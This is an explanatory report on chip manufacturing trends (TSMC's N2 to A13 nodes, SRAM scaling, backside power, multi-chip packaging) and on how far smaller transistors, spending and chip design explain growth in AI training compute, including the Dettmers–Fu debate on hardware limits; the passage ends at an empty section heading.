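TSMC gives each generation of manufacturing, or process node, a name that sounds like a measurement. N2 is "2 nanometres" and A16 is "16 angstroms", or 1.6 nanometres. These names no longer match the size of anything in the transistor, as ilSoftware's *TSMC prepara i chip A16* explains. N2 went into volume production in 2025, and N2P is an improved version of it. TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* and TSMC (2026) give these figures for the nodes that follow:

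| Node | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Or power at the same speed | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | N2P | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower | up to 1.1 times as dense |
| A14 | N2 | up to 15% higher | up to 30% lower | over 1.2 times as dense (logic only) |
| A13 | A14 | small gains | small gains | 6% less area |

A customer can get the full gain in speed or the full saving in power, but not both. A16's production date depends on what counts as production. IBTimes Australia's *TSMC Completes 1.6nm A16 Chip Process, Widening Technology Gap With Rival Samsung* (2026) reports a start in the last quarter of 2026, while Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* lists high-volume production for 2027. A14 is due in 2028, and A13 and A12 should follow in 2029. A12 is a version of A14 that receives its power from the back of the chip. Samsung, TSMC's main rival,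 has postponed its "1.4-nanometre" process from 2027 to 2029.

These steps are far smaller than the old ones. At Moore's pace, density would grow 2.8-fold in the three years between N2 and A14. TSMC expects the density of logic, the circuits that calculate, to grow about 1.2-fold. At that rate, logic density would take ten or eleven years to double.

A13 is a direct shrink of A14 by 3% in each direction. In *TSMCも次世代「CFET」の全貌を披露！*, 大原 (2026) calculates that shrinking a large chip of 20 by 30 millimetres this much lets a silicon wafer hold 98 chips instead of 93. About 57 of them work instead of 53, a gain of 7.5%. But 大原 expects the heat per unit of area to rise, which it would not do under Dennard's rules, and this could rule out A13 for the hottest chips.

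We can use the same rules to estimate roughly how much of the energy saving still comes from shrinking. If density rises by k², the power needed to run the same circuit at the same speed should fall by k³. The table compares that prediction with TSMC's own figures, including those for its late-2010s N7 node.

| Step | Logic density | Power saving by Dennard's rules | Power saving stated by TSMC |
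|---|---|---|---|
| N16 to N7 | 3 times | 81% | 55% |
| N3E to N2P | 1.2 times | 24% | 36% |
| N2 to A14 | 1.2 times | 24% | up to 30% |

From N16 to N7, transistors shrank a lot but saved less energy than Dennard's rules predict, because the voltage could not fall in proportion. In the two later steps, the circuits hardly shrink but save more energy than the rules predict. The comparison is crude, since TSMC chooses which results to advertise and can raise density without shrinking the transistors themselves. Still, it suggests that much of the recent improvement has come from something other than smaller transistors.

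### Why on-chip memory stopped shrinking

A processor keeps the data it is working on in a small, fast memory on the chip called SRAM. Each SRAM cell uses six transistors to store a single 1 or 0. Four of them form two inverters connected in a loop, so that each inverter's output holds the other in its current state. The other two connect the cell to the rest of the chip when the processor needs to read or change the stored value.

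TSMC's densest memory cell has occupied about 0.021 square micrometres on N5, N3 and N2, according to Comptoir Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026). Intel's latest process, 18A, has a cell of the same size. A cell's six transistors have to be closely matched, or reading the cell may accidentally change its contents. Smaller transistors are harder to match because a difference of a few atoms has a larger effect. A big chip has hundreds of millions of cells, and nearly all of them must work.

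From the early 2010s to N3, each transistor's channel consisted of one or more upright fins of silicon. As fins improved, designers of logic circuits could get the same speed from fewer of them. TSMC's N3X process, for example, lets customers replace a mixture of two-fin and three-fin circuits with two-fin circuits alone, which saves 9% of the area. Memory designers couldn't shrink their densest cells this way because those cells already used one fin per transistor.

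As a result, memory takes up a growing share of each chip. When TSMC quotes a density for a whole chip, it assumes that 50% of the area is logic, 30% is memory (SRAM) and 20% is analogue circuits. If the logic became twice as dense and nothing else changed, the chip would shrink by only 25%, and memory would fill 40% of it.

A14 should bring the first substantial reduction in memory cell size in several generations. IT之家's *台积电将于 IEDM 2026 首次公开 A14 工艺细节* (2026) reports that TSMC's paper for a December 2026 conference describes a cell of less than 0.017 square micrometres, at least 19% smaller than N5's. Schilling's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund* (2026) puts the gain in memory density at 28%, compared with 6% from N5 to N3E and 11% from N3E to N2. Density rose slightly in those earlier steps although the cell stayed the same size, probably because the circuits around the cells improved. The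 A14 figures deserve some caution, because an article in late 2024 expected a cell of about this size on N2, where the cell did not shrink. N5 entered production in 2020, so even if A14 arrives on time, the cell will have shrunk by only about a fifth in eight years.

### New shapes and power from behind

If leakage keeps voltages up, one remedy is to give the gate better control over the channel. In older transistors, the gate lay flat on top of the channel and controlled it from one side. A gate wrapped around a fin controls it from three sides. In N2 and later nodes, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet on all four sides. With better control, the transistor leaks less current when it is off and switches faster.

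The next step is probably to stack transistors. A complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, puts an n-type transistor and a p-type transistor one above the other, so the pair takes up about as much room as one. At a conference in 2026, Intel described working CFET inverters whose gates repeat every 45 nanometres, according to the VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026). (Names like "1.6 nanometres" have little to do with real dimensions.) TSMC has built a working memory cell from CFETs, and 大原 thinks the company may move directly to CFETs after A12, skipping an intermediate design that would have saved only a little space.

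The wiring has also changed. Until recently, the power and signal wires all ran through layers on the front of the chip. As circuits shrink, these wires become crowded and thin, and thin wires have more resistance, so some of the voltage is lost on the way to the transistors. An AI chip that uses 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts draws 1,250 amperes. At that current, a resistance of just 0.00004 ohms loses 0.05 volts, or 6% of the supply, and turns more than 60 watts into heat.

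황 (2026) explains in *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망* that TSMC's A16 process moves the power wiring to the back of the chip and connects it directly to each transistor's source and drain through vertical contacts. This leaves the front for the signal wires. Intel was the first to move the power wiring to the back, in the 18A process used for its Panther Lake processors, as Wccftech notes. According to AnandTech's *TSMC's 1.6nm Technology Announced for Late 2026*, Intel and TSMC connect the wiring differently, and the research centre imec developed a third method.

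A16 has about the same gate density as N2P. 大原 (2026), in *TSMCのA16プロセスの詳細が判明！*, suggests that most of A16's improvement comes from moving the power wiring to the back of the chip, not from the transistors. If so, TSMC is getting up to 10% more speed, or up to 20% lower power use, with almost no shrinking. But a manufacturer can make that move only once, so it can't repeat the gain in every generation.

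### Several chips in one package

Manufacturers can also put more transistors into a product by using more silicon. A lithography machine can print only about 8.6 square centimetres at once, an area known as a reticle, which limits the size of a single chip. To get past this limit, manufacturers mount several chips side by side on a base with very fine wiring and sell the result as one processor. Moore raised a similar idea in 1965, when he wrote that it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller parts in separate packages.

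Smaller chips can be cheaper partly because each is less likely to have a defect. With an average of 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 45% of 8-square-centimetre chips have no defects, compared with 67% of chips half that size. A manufacturer that tests the small chips before joining them therefore throws away less silicon.

NVIDIA's Rubin processor has two large computing chips and eight stacks of memory. By 2028, TSMC plans to fit about ten large computing chips and 20 memory stacks into a package 14 times the size of a reticle. That is five times as many computing chips as Rubin has, a much larger increase than the 20% or so a customer gets from moving to A14. TSMC also plans to stack A14 chips directly on top of one another from 2029. According to Design & Reuse, the company expects its capacity for this kind of packaging to grow by more than 80% a year through 2027.

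Large packages are difficult to make because their materials expand by different amounts as the chips heat up, which can bend or crack the package. Ian Cutress, a chip analyst, said Rubin had such problems and that TSMC had not explained how it would solve them for larger packages. TSMC has also delayed a processor the size of a whole wafer. In April 2025, it scheduled production for 2027 (TSMC, 2025), but a year later it expected production in 2029.

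Joining chips in one package also lowers the price of computing less than shrinking transistors did. A shrink put twice as many transistors on the same piece of silicon, whereas ten chips in a package need ten times as much silicon as one chip and almost ten times as much power. The main advantage of a shared package is that the chips can exchange data faster and with less energy than they could on separate circuit boards.

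### Is Moore's law over?

Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, has said that Moore's law no longer holds. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights thinks it is "morphing" from a law about one chip into one about a package of several chips. According to VnEconomy, however, shrinking will not reach a limit for at least another four or five years.

Hutcheson's version fits the long-term growth in transistor counts well. Moore's line reached about 65,000 components in 1975, and Rubin has 336 billion transistors. That is about 22 doublings in 51 years, or one every 2.3 years, slightly slower than Moore predicted. But the average does not show the recent slowdown in density, and Rubin needs two chips to reach its total.

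Huang's view is closer to what Moore wrote in 1965, which was about the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. A larger package holds more transistors but doesn't necessarily make each one cheaper. If AI chips improve mainly through larger packages, they can keep getting more powerful, but much of the improvement will have to come from spending more on silicon and electricity, or from chip designs better suited to AI.

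## How much of AI's growth in computing came from smaller transistors?

From the 1950s until about 2010, the computing used to train leading AI programs grew at roughly the pace of Moore's law. After that it grew more than three times as fast, even though shrinking transistors brought smaller gains than before.

### From the perceptron to Grok 4

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of 123 milestone programs. Among the 19 from before 2010, training compute grew from about 30,000 FLOP in 1952 to 2 × 10¹⁴, doubling every 21 months. On that trend line, a program from 1958, the year of Rosenblatt's perceptron, would have used about 300,000 FLOP. Even a hypothetical network with 20 connections, trained ten times over on 1,000 examples, would need four times as much.

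Moore's doubling time of 24 months is well within the margin of error of 17 to 29 months. But faster machines don't fully explain the match, because by Moravec's figures the typical AI computer ran at about 1 MIPS from the mid-1960s to the late 1980s. If such a machine did a million operations a second, a run on the trend line would have taken about five seconds in 1965 and 16 hours in 1989. Researchers got much of their extra compute by running programs for longer, which they could do because cheaper transistors had made it possible for each of them to have a workstation.

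Around 2010, researchers began to train neural networks on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed to draw video-game images by doing many calculations in parallel. Most of the notable results of 2012–2014 used one to eight GPUs, according to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. Large companies with much bigger budgets joined in from late 2015. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for five well-known models. The last column shows what AlexNet's training compute would have grown to if it had doubled every two years.

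| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | AlexNet's compute at Moore's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| AlphaGo | January 2016 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 6.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ |

Training compute grew about a billion-fold in less than 13 years, while Moore's law would have given an 84-fold increase. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020 (range 4 to 6). In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

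Estimates for single models are much less reliable than the trend. One of Epoch AI's tables lists GPT-4.5 at about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and another lists it at less than a third of that. Such errors can make growth appear to stop. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Alex Lyzhov argued in 2021 that growth had stalled, citing GPT-3's use of only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. Epoch AI's table now puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would make GPT-3's run nearly 480 times as large. That estimate also weakens OpenAI's 2018 claim that compute had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. By Epoch AI's numbers, it grew about 1,400-fold.

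### Three quarters money, one quarter chips

According to Epoch AI's November 2026 growth rates, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold, which together would raise compute about 5.2-fold a year. Over five years, spending alone would raise compute 525-fold and better chips alone would raise it 7.3-fold, but together they would raise it about 3,900-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, spending accounts for 76% of the growth and chips for 24%.

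The chip series starts only in 2023, and Epoch AI gives no starting year for costs. An older Epoch AI series has training costs rising only 2.4 times a year among large models released since 2016, which would raise the chips' share to 31%. It is therefore worth checking the split against comparisons in which both factors cover the same period:

| Comparison | Total growth | From spending | From better chips | Chips' share |
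|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends of November 2026, per year | 5.2-fold | 3.5-fold | 1.49-fold | 24% |
| GPT-3 to Grok 4 | 1,600-fold | 250-fold | 6.5-fold | 25% |
| AI chips sold per quarter, early 2023 to late 2025 | 40-fold | 16-fold | 2.5-fold | 25% |
| Largest training runs since 2018, per year | 3.6-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.41-fold | 27% |

The second row uses Epoch AI's cost estimates of about $2 million for GPT-3 and $500 million for Grok 4, in 2023 dollars. The third row covers all purchases of AI chips, whether for training or for running finished models. This spending rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's sales data.

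The fourth row measures the speed of each chip instead of its performance per dollar, so it leaves out the rising price of chips. It also shows that the extra spending bought more chips and longer use of them. Epoch AI found that the number of chips in a training run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year and the length of the run by a factor of 1.53. A company that trains for six months instead of three gets twice the compute from the same chips, but it can't use them for anything else during the extra three months. The row's total is a little below the 4.2-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured directly, because some models lack data on some of the factors.

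All four rows rely on Epoch AI's data, so they are not independent, but they agree with OpenAI's explanation from 2018. OpenAI wrote that custom chips had helped, but that the growth came mainly from researchers using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them.

Before 2010, training compute grew by a factor of about 1.48 a year, almost the same as the recent growth in performance per dollar. The match is partly coincidence, but it suggests that chips have kept improving at about their old pace and that, since 2010, companies have also bought far more of them.

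### A thousandfold gain on one chip

Chips can improve through better design as well as smaller transistors, and performance per dollar doesn't distinguish between them. Bill Dally's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a conference talk by NVIDIA's chief scientist, does. It compares the K20X, an NVIDIA chip from 2012, with the H100, which came out ten years later. Their top speeds are about 4 trillion and 4,000 trillion operations a second. Journalists have named this thousandfold gain "Huang's law", after NVIDIA's head. Dally divided it into four parts:

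| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler number formats | about 16 | 40% |
| More complex instructions | about 12.5 | 37% |
| Newer manufacturing processes | about 2.5 | 13% |
| Sparsity (skipping zeros) | about 2 | 10% |
| All together | about 1,000 | 100% |

The largest gain came from using shorter numbers. The K20X calculated with 32-bit numbers, which have 32 binary digits, while the H100 can use 8-bit ones. To multiply two numbers by hand, you multiply every digit of one by every digit of the other, and binary works the same way. Two 8-bit numbers take 8 × 8 = 64 single-digit multiplications, and two 32-bit numbers take 32 × 32 = 1,024, which is 16 times as many.

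Dally's figures for real circuits are close to this. They come from an older, 45-nanometre process, and a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule:

| Circuit | Energy per multiplication | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit whole numbers | 0.2 picojoules | 282 square micrometres |
| 32-bit whole numbers | 3.1 picojoules | 3,495 square micrometres |
| 32-bit numbers with a fractional part | 3.7 picojoules | 7,700 square micrometres |

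A multiplier for 32-bit fractional numbers takes up as much space on a chip as 27 multipliers for 8-bit whole numbers. Shorter numbers also take less energy to move. Reading 32 bits from memory outside the chip takes 640 picojoules, over 170 times as much energy as a 32-bit multiplication, and the same read can fetch four 8-bit numbers instead of one 32-bit number.

The drawback is that numbers are stored less accurately. With 255 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, a connection strength of 0.7316 is stored as 0.7323. Such errors usually do little harm in neural networks because each result adds up thousands of products, and many of the errors cancel out. Calculating a bank's accounts or a rocket's flight path requires more accuracy, so this gain is specific to AI and a few similar uses.

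The second gain came from doing more work per instruction. Before a chip can calculate, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers, which uses about 30 picojoules on Dally's figures. That is 20 times the 1.5 picojoules needed for a single 16-bit multiplication and addition. Newer chips have an instruction that multiplies whole blocks of numbers. Its arithmetic uses about 110 picojoules, as much as about 73 of the single operations. Done one at a time, those operations would use 73 × 31.5 = 2,300 picojoules, but the block instruction uses about 140 because it prepares only once. Ordinary processors are far more wasteful because they are built to handle any kind of program. In one that Dally cites, an instruction to add two 16-bit numbers uses 250 picojoules, 99.99% of it overhead.

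Sparsity means leaving out multiplications by zero. Suppose four connections have strengths of 0.9, 0.02, −0.6 and 0.01. A developer can set the two weakest to zero with little effect on the result, and the chip then does two multiplications instead of four. NVIDIA's chips can do this only if at least two strengths in every group of four are zero, so the developer has to prepare the network first. Without sparsity, the H100's top speed is about 2,000 trillion operations a second and the ten-year gain is 500-fold.

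The remaining factor is manufacturing. NVIDIA went from a "28-nanometre" process to a "5-nanometre" one in those ten years. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* reports that Dally credited this change with only a 2.5-fold improvement. Moore's law would give a 32-fold increase in transistors over the same period.

### Did the transistors hardly matter?

There is good evidence that design matters more to AI chips than it used to, though Dally's table doesn't show that they have stopped depending on smaller transistors. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) tracks chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Their speed with 16-bit numbers, which AI uses, doubled every 1.43 years. Their speed with 64-bit numbers, which scientists use for precise simulations, doubled only every 2 to 3.8 years. Over ten years, that is about a 127-fold increase for 16-bit numbers and a 6-fold to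 29-fold increase for 64-bit numbers. Both kinds of arithmetic run on chips made of the same transistors, so the difference must come from how NVIDIA chose to use them.

But Dally's thousandfold gain is in the top speed of one chip doing inference, which means running a finished model. Training often needs numbers with more bits, because it makes many tiny adjustments that 8-bit numbers may round away. Top speed also leaves out gains from better software, which alone made NVIDIA's existing A100 chips up to 2.5 times as fast on a set of standard training tests in two and a half years.

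Comparing chips on the same number format is a fairer test of the transistors. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) did this for 47 AI chips and found that their speed on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.3 years, close to Moore's law. At that rate, it would grow 20-fold in ten years. The H100 fits this trend. Its 32-bit speed is about 66 trillion operations a second, which is about a thirtieth of its 8-bit speed and 17 times the K20X's 32-bit speed. Shorter numbers, block instructions and sparsity contribute nothing to this 17-fold gain, yet it is almost seven times the 2.5-fold gain that Dally credits to manufacturing.

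Dally's slides don't show how he arrived at 2.5. He may have counted only the improvement in each transistor's speed or energy use, and not the increase in the number of transistors on a chip. That number rose from about 7 billion on the K20X to 80 billion on the H100. Because the H100 is also nearly 50% larger, the number of transistors per unit of area rose about 8-fold.

Smaller transistors gave the designers room for the new circuits. At the density of 2012 chips, the H100's 80 billion transistors would cover more than 60 square centimetres, about seven times the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once. NVIDIA could have added 8-bit multipliers and block instructions to a 2012 chip, and they would have helped, but the chip would have had room for far fewer of these circuits.

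Dally's four factors therefore depend on one another, as hardware and software did in the contest between old and new SAT solvers. His 13% is a low estimate of what manufacturing contributed. Crediting smaller transistors with the whole 17-fold gain in 32-bit speed would raise their share of the thousandfold improvement to 41%. That is too high, because part of the gain came from the H100's greater size and from designers improving the layout of the older circuits.

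### The Blackwell jump

Recent prices offer another test of how much shrinking matters. Epoch AI's figure of 1.49 times a year is an average over three very uneven years. From the start of 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled within a year, as buyers switched from the H100 to NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell. By the end of 2025, Blackwell chips made up 79% of spending. The average is uncertain because it comes from only three years of data with one big jump, and Epoch AI gives a range of 36% to 66% a year.

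Epoch AI multiplies each chip's top speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works on, which gives "bit-operations" per second, so the series isn't tied to one number format. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 16,000 trillion bit-operations. It is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so the result is the same. At the H100's 2025 price of $26,000, a dollar bought about 610 billion bit-operations a second. The average for all the chips sold rose from 560 billion per dollar at the start of 2023 to 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025.

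This measure prevents a chip from looking twice as good just because its maker quotes its speed on numbers half as long. But Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* notes that Epoch AI doesn't adjust training compute this way, and counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one. A company that switches its training from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers therefore gets up to twice as many FLOP per dollar, but the price series doesn't include this gain. If leading companies made that switch over five years, it would add about 15% a year to FLOP per dollar and raise the chips' share of growth from 24% to about 30%.

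Smaller transistors can't explain much of the Blackwell jump, because NVIDIA's H100 and Blackwell chips use closely related versions of the same TSMC process. Instead, each Blackwell processor joins two large chips in one package and can calculate with 4-bit numbers.

Chip prices also depend on factors unrelated to engineering. After inflation, the H100 gave buyers 25% more performance per dollar at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023, although the chip hadn't changed. Google's TPU v6e appears to offer 2.5 times the performance per dollar of NVIDIA's best Blackwell chip, largely because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the price of NVIDIA's chip includes NVIDIA's profit. A price war could therefore raise performance per dollar for a few years even if no chip improved. Such effects matter less over longer periods. In the 2026 study of NVIDIA's chips,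 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years while prices doubled about every five, so speed per dollar grew by a factor of roughly 1.41 a year over nearly two decades.

Smaller transistors account for roughly 3% to 10% of the growth in training compute since about 2012, measured in orders of magnitude. This estimate multiplies two shares: better chips account for about 24% of the growth, and smaller transistors account for between 13% and 41% of the improvement in chips. The calculation applies figures for inference to training, and the years don't match exactly, but no plausible correction would make smaller transistors the main cause of the growth.

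Even a small share of the growth in computing, measured in orders of magnitude, can be worth a lot of money. If the chips used for Grok 4 had cost the same but been 2.5 times slower, the training run would have cost about $1.25 billion instead of $500 million. If they had been 17 times slower, it would have cost $8.5 billion.

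## Will hardware limits stop AI progress?

Smaller transistors have contributed only a small part of the growth in AI's computing power, so that growth would not stop just because transistors stopped shrinking. The threat to AI progress would be greater if chips stopped improving in every way, or if companies could no longer afford to buy so many more of them each year. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers (2025) argues that both are about to happen. Dettmers teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and is known for methods for running neural networks using fewer bits per number.

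### Dettmers's argument

A computer has to bring numbers together before it can calculate with them. Smaller transistors made calculation much more efficient, but how efficiently data moves depends on distance. For example, large caches (memories on the chip) are slower than small ones built with the same technology because their data is further away. Dettmers writes that a manufacturer could easily build a chip that does 10 billion billion operations a second, but that no memory could supply it with numbers fast enough to make the speed useful.

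Dettmers adds a general rule that "linear progress needs exponential resources". Suppose each equal step of improvement in AI takes ten times as much computing as the last. Every step costs the same if chips deliver ten times as much computing per dollar between steps, but if chips stop improving, a $1 million step is followed by steps costing $10 million and $100 million. He thinks ideas follow the same rule, because most new ideas in a mature field are refinements of old ones. He considers the transformer close to the physical optimum, so he doesn't expect a new design to sustain the trend.

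Dettmers then claims that chips have stopped improving. In his view, performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and since then manufacturers have relied on features they can add only once, such as 16-bit numbers, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers, faster memory, and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. His own research suggests that further changes to number formats will save memory only by reducing speed, or increase speed only by using more memory. Companies can still improve the way they connect chips in racks and data centres, but he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027, which would leave "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

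He still thinks AI is useful. A month later he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. He also disclosed that an AI model had produced over 95% of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, mostly from his dictation.

### Counting operations per byte

We can measure the memory bottleneck by comparing how fast a chip calculates with how fast it reads. NVIDIA's Rubin processor does 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second and reads 22 trillion bytes a second from its 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Wccftech:

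4,000 trillion ÷ 22 trillion ≈ 182 operations per byte

The processor therefore has to do 182 operations with every byte it reads, or some of its arithmetic circuits will sit idle. A language model answering one user does far fewer. For each word, it reads every connection strength it needs, which takes two bytes at 16 bits, and does one multiplication and one addition with it. That is one operation per byte. The table gives the times for a model that uses 100 billion strengths, or 200 gigabytes, for each word:

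| | One user | 182 users at once |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read the strengths | 9.1 milliseconds | 9.1 milliseconds |
| Time for the arithmetic | 0.05 milliseconds | 9.1 milliseconds |
| Arithmetic capacity in use | 0.5% | up to 100% |

Companies therefore handle many users' requests together, reading the strengths once for all of them. Web Directions' *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* says that reading all of a chip's main memory typically takes 15–20 milliseconds, which affects the best number of requests to combine. Combining requests helps less in long conversations, because the model also has to read stored data about each user's earlier words, which users can't share. Dettmers calls moving this data efficiently one of the most important problems in AI infrastructure.

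Reading also uses far more energy than arithmetic, as Dally's figures for older circuits showed. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put a 16-bit operation at about 0.15 picojoules and reading a single bit from a chip's main memory at about 5 picojoules. Reading one 16-bit strength takes about 80 picojoules. Even when one reading serves 182 users, their 364 operations use about 55 picojoules. Dettmers is right that moving data usually takes more energy than calculating with it.

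It is less clear that the bottleneck is getting worse. NVIDIA's H100, from 2022, can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read 3.35 trillion bytes from memory in that time, so it can do 295 operations for each byte it reads. Between the H100 and Rubin, memory speed grew faster than 16-bit arithmetic speed, so this ratio fell. But Rubin is much faster with 4-bit numbers, and about 570 users would have to share each read from memory to use that speed fully.

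### Dan Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who works at the University of California, San Diego, and the computing company Together AI, replied to Dettmers a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Large training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' top speed, and companies running finished models often use less than 10%. Fu thinks that better software and training with 4-bit numbers could recover much of the unused speed. He also points out that companies had trained the models of 2025 on older hardware, so nobody had yet seen what the newest and largest clusters of chips could produce.

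AI companies could get more computing out of the chips they already have. The Information reports that an internal memo at Elon Musk's company xAI showed it was getting about 11% of the top speed of its roughly 500,000 NVIDIA chips. A company that reached 40% could do the same work with about 140,000 chips. Newer hardware also makes larger training runs possible. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If it ran for three months at 40% of its top speed, it would do about 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly nine times as much as Grok 4's training.

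But using chips more fully is also a gain that companies can make only once. Raising utilization from 20% to 40% doubles the useful computing, which equals about five months of growth at the recent pace of fivefold a year. Software also can't recover all the unused capacity. In the worked example, a chip serving ten users at once would use about 5% of its arithmetic capacity even with perfect software, because it would spend the rest of the time waiting for memory. Some of the capacity that Fu describes as wasted is therefore lost to this memory bottleneck, which Dettmers considers a physical limit.

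By the time Fu and Dettmers debated on The MAD Podcast in January 2026 (*The End of GPU Scaling?*), they agreed that AI's impact would depend on how useful it was and how widely people adopted it.

### Dettmers's forecasts a year later

Chips have kept improving. Their performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, and that measure excludes gains from using shorter numbers, so 4-bit arithmetic can't explain the growth. Ibarra et al. (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, report early tests of the next generation of chips, Rubin. Running DeepSeek R1, Rubin racks delivered 5 times the performance per dollar and 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation's racks.

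NVIDIA quotes one of its customers as reporting a tenfold gain per megawatt, so the result evidently depends on how people run the test. The test also covers only running a finished model, not training one. Even so, a fivefold gain in one generation is hard to reconcile with Dettmers's statement that chips "will no longer improve meaningfully". He could reply that much of the gain came from designing the whole rack together, which he expected to keep bringing improvements until 2026 or 2027. The generation after Rubin will be a better test of his claim.

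Dettmers also suggested that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau in AI's abilities, but the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising by about 14 points a year in 2026. He warned that expensive hardware could become a liability if research and software improved AI more than scale did. Companies still want more hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter essay from May, reports that the price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year.

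Dettmers has stronger evidence about ever larger training runs. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Lockwood (2026) describes supporting a huge run at Microsoft as an engineer. Lockwood says OpenAI used an enormous new supercomputer to train the intended successor to GPT-4, but the resulting model "wasn't very good". In September 2026 the largest known run was still Grok 4's, which was more than a year old, although companies publish little about their newest models. AI kept improving anyway, which suggests it can advance for a year or more without much larger runs. Dettmers's deadline of one or two years runs until the end of 2027.

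### The least energy a transistor can use

Physics does set a limit on ordinary chips. Landauer's principle, named after the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer, states that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Heat alone would often flip a transistor that used so little, so a reliable one needs perhaps 10 to 100 times as much. Ho and colleagues use a range from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules for the best possible switch. Existing circuits use at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules, 100 times the top of that range.

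To get from a switch to a calculation, Ho and colleagues count the switches. A simple 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which roughly a tenth switch during each operation. Real chips need far more circuitry to control the work, so the estimate runs from 30 to 3,000 switches per operation. The wires between transistors have to fill with charge too:

wire energy = capacitance per metre × average length × number of wires × voltage²

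The capacitance per metre of wire has hardly changed in fifteen years, so designers can reduce the energy wires use only by shortening them or lowering the voltage. In the middle of Ho and colleagues' ranges, the wires use about as much energy as the transistors.

Combining these ranges gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit multiplication takes about 16 times as much work, so this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. Other estimates of the possible improvement are far lower. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the practical floor at about 0.1 picojoules per operation, a seventh of what the H100 uses. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023), a set of slides from Sandia, an American national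 laboratory, puts conventional chips only about a factor of ten from their limit.

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) provides a rate of improvement, so we can work out how long each margin would last:

| Estimate | Room for improvement | Years at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| *Neuromorphic Computing* | 7-fold | 6 |
| Sandia | 10-fold | 7 |
| Ho and colleagues, low | 41-fold | 11 |
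| Ho and colleagues, central | 207-fold | 16 |
| Ho and colleagues, high | 1,040-fold | 21 |

The low and high rows are one standard deviation from the central estimate. The years are counted from 2022 or 2023, so chips would reach the most pessimistic limits around 2028–2030 and Ho and colleagues' limits between 2033 and 2043. Their central estimate requires improvements that designers have struggled to make. For example, it assumes that chips will run at 0.1 to 0.6 volts, although leakage has kept them at about 0.7. At 0.7 volts, the wires would use about eight times as much energy as at the middle of that range. The lower estimates may therefore be better guides to what manufacturers can achieve with familiar designs.

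All these limits apply to circuits that turn the energy used in each switching operation into heat. An adiabatic circuit charges its transistors gradually and recovers most of the energy afterwards. Sandia thinks this could improve efficiency more than a hundredfold, but adiabatic circuits work best at low speeds, and manufacturers would have to redesign their chips substantially.

An energy limit would also limit how far the price of computing could fall. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If chips became free but no more efficient, the same computing would still cost about a tenth as much as before.

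### Memory, packaging and electricity

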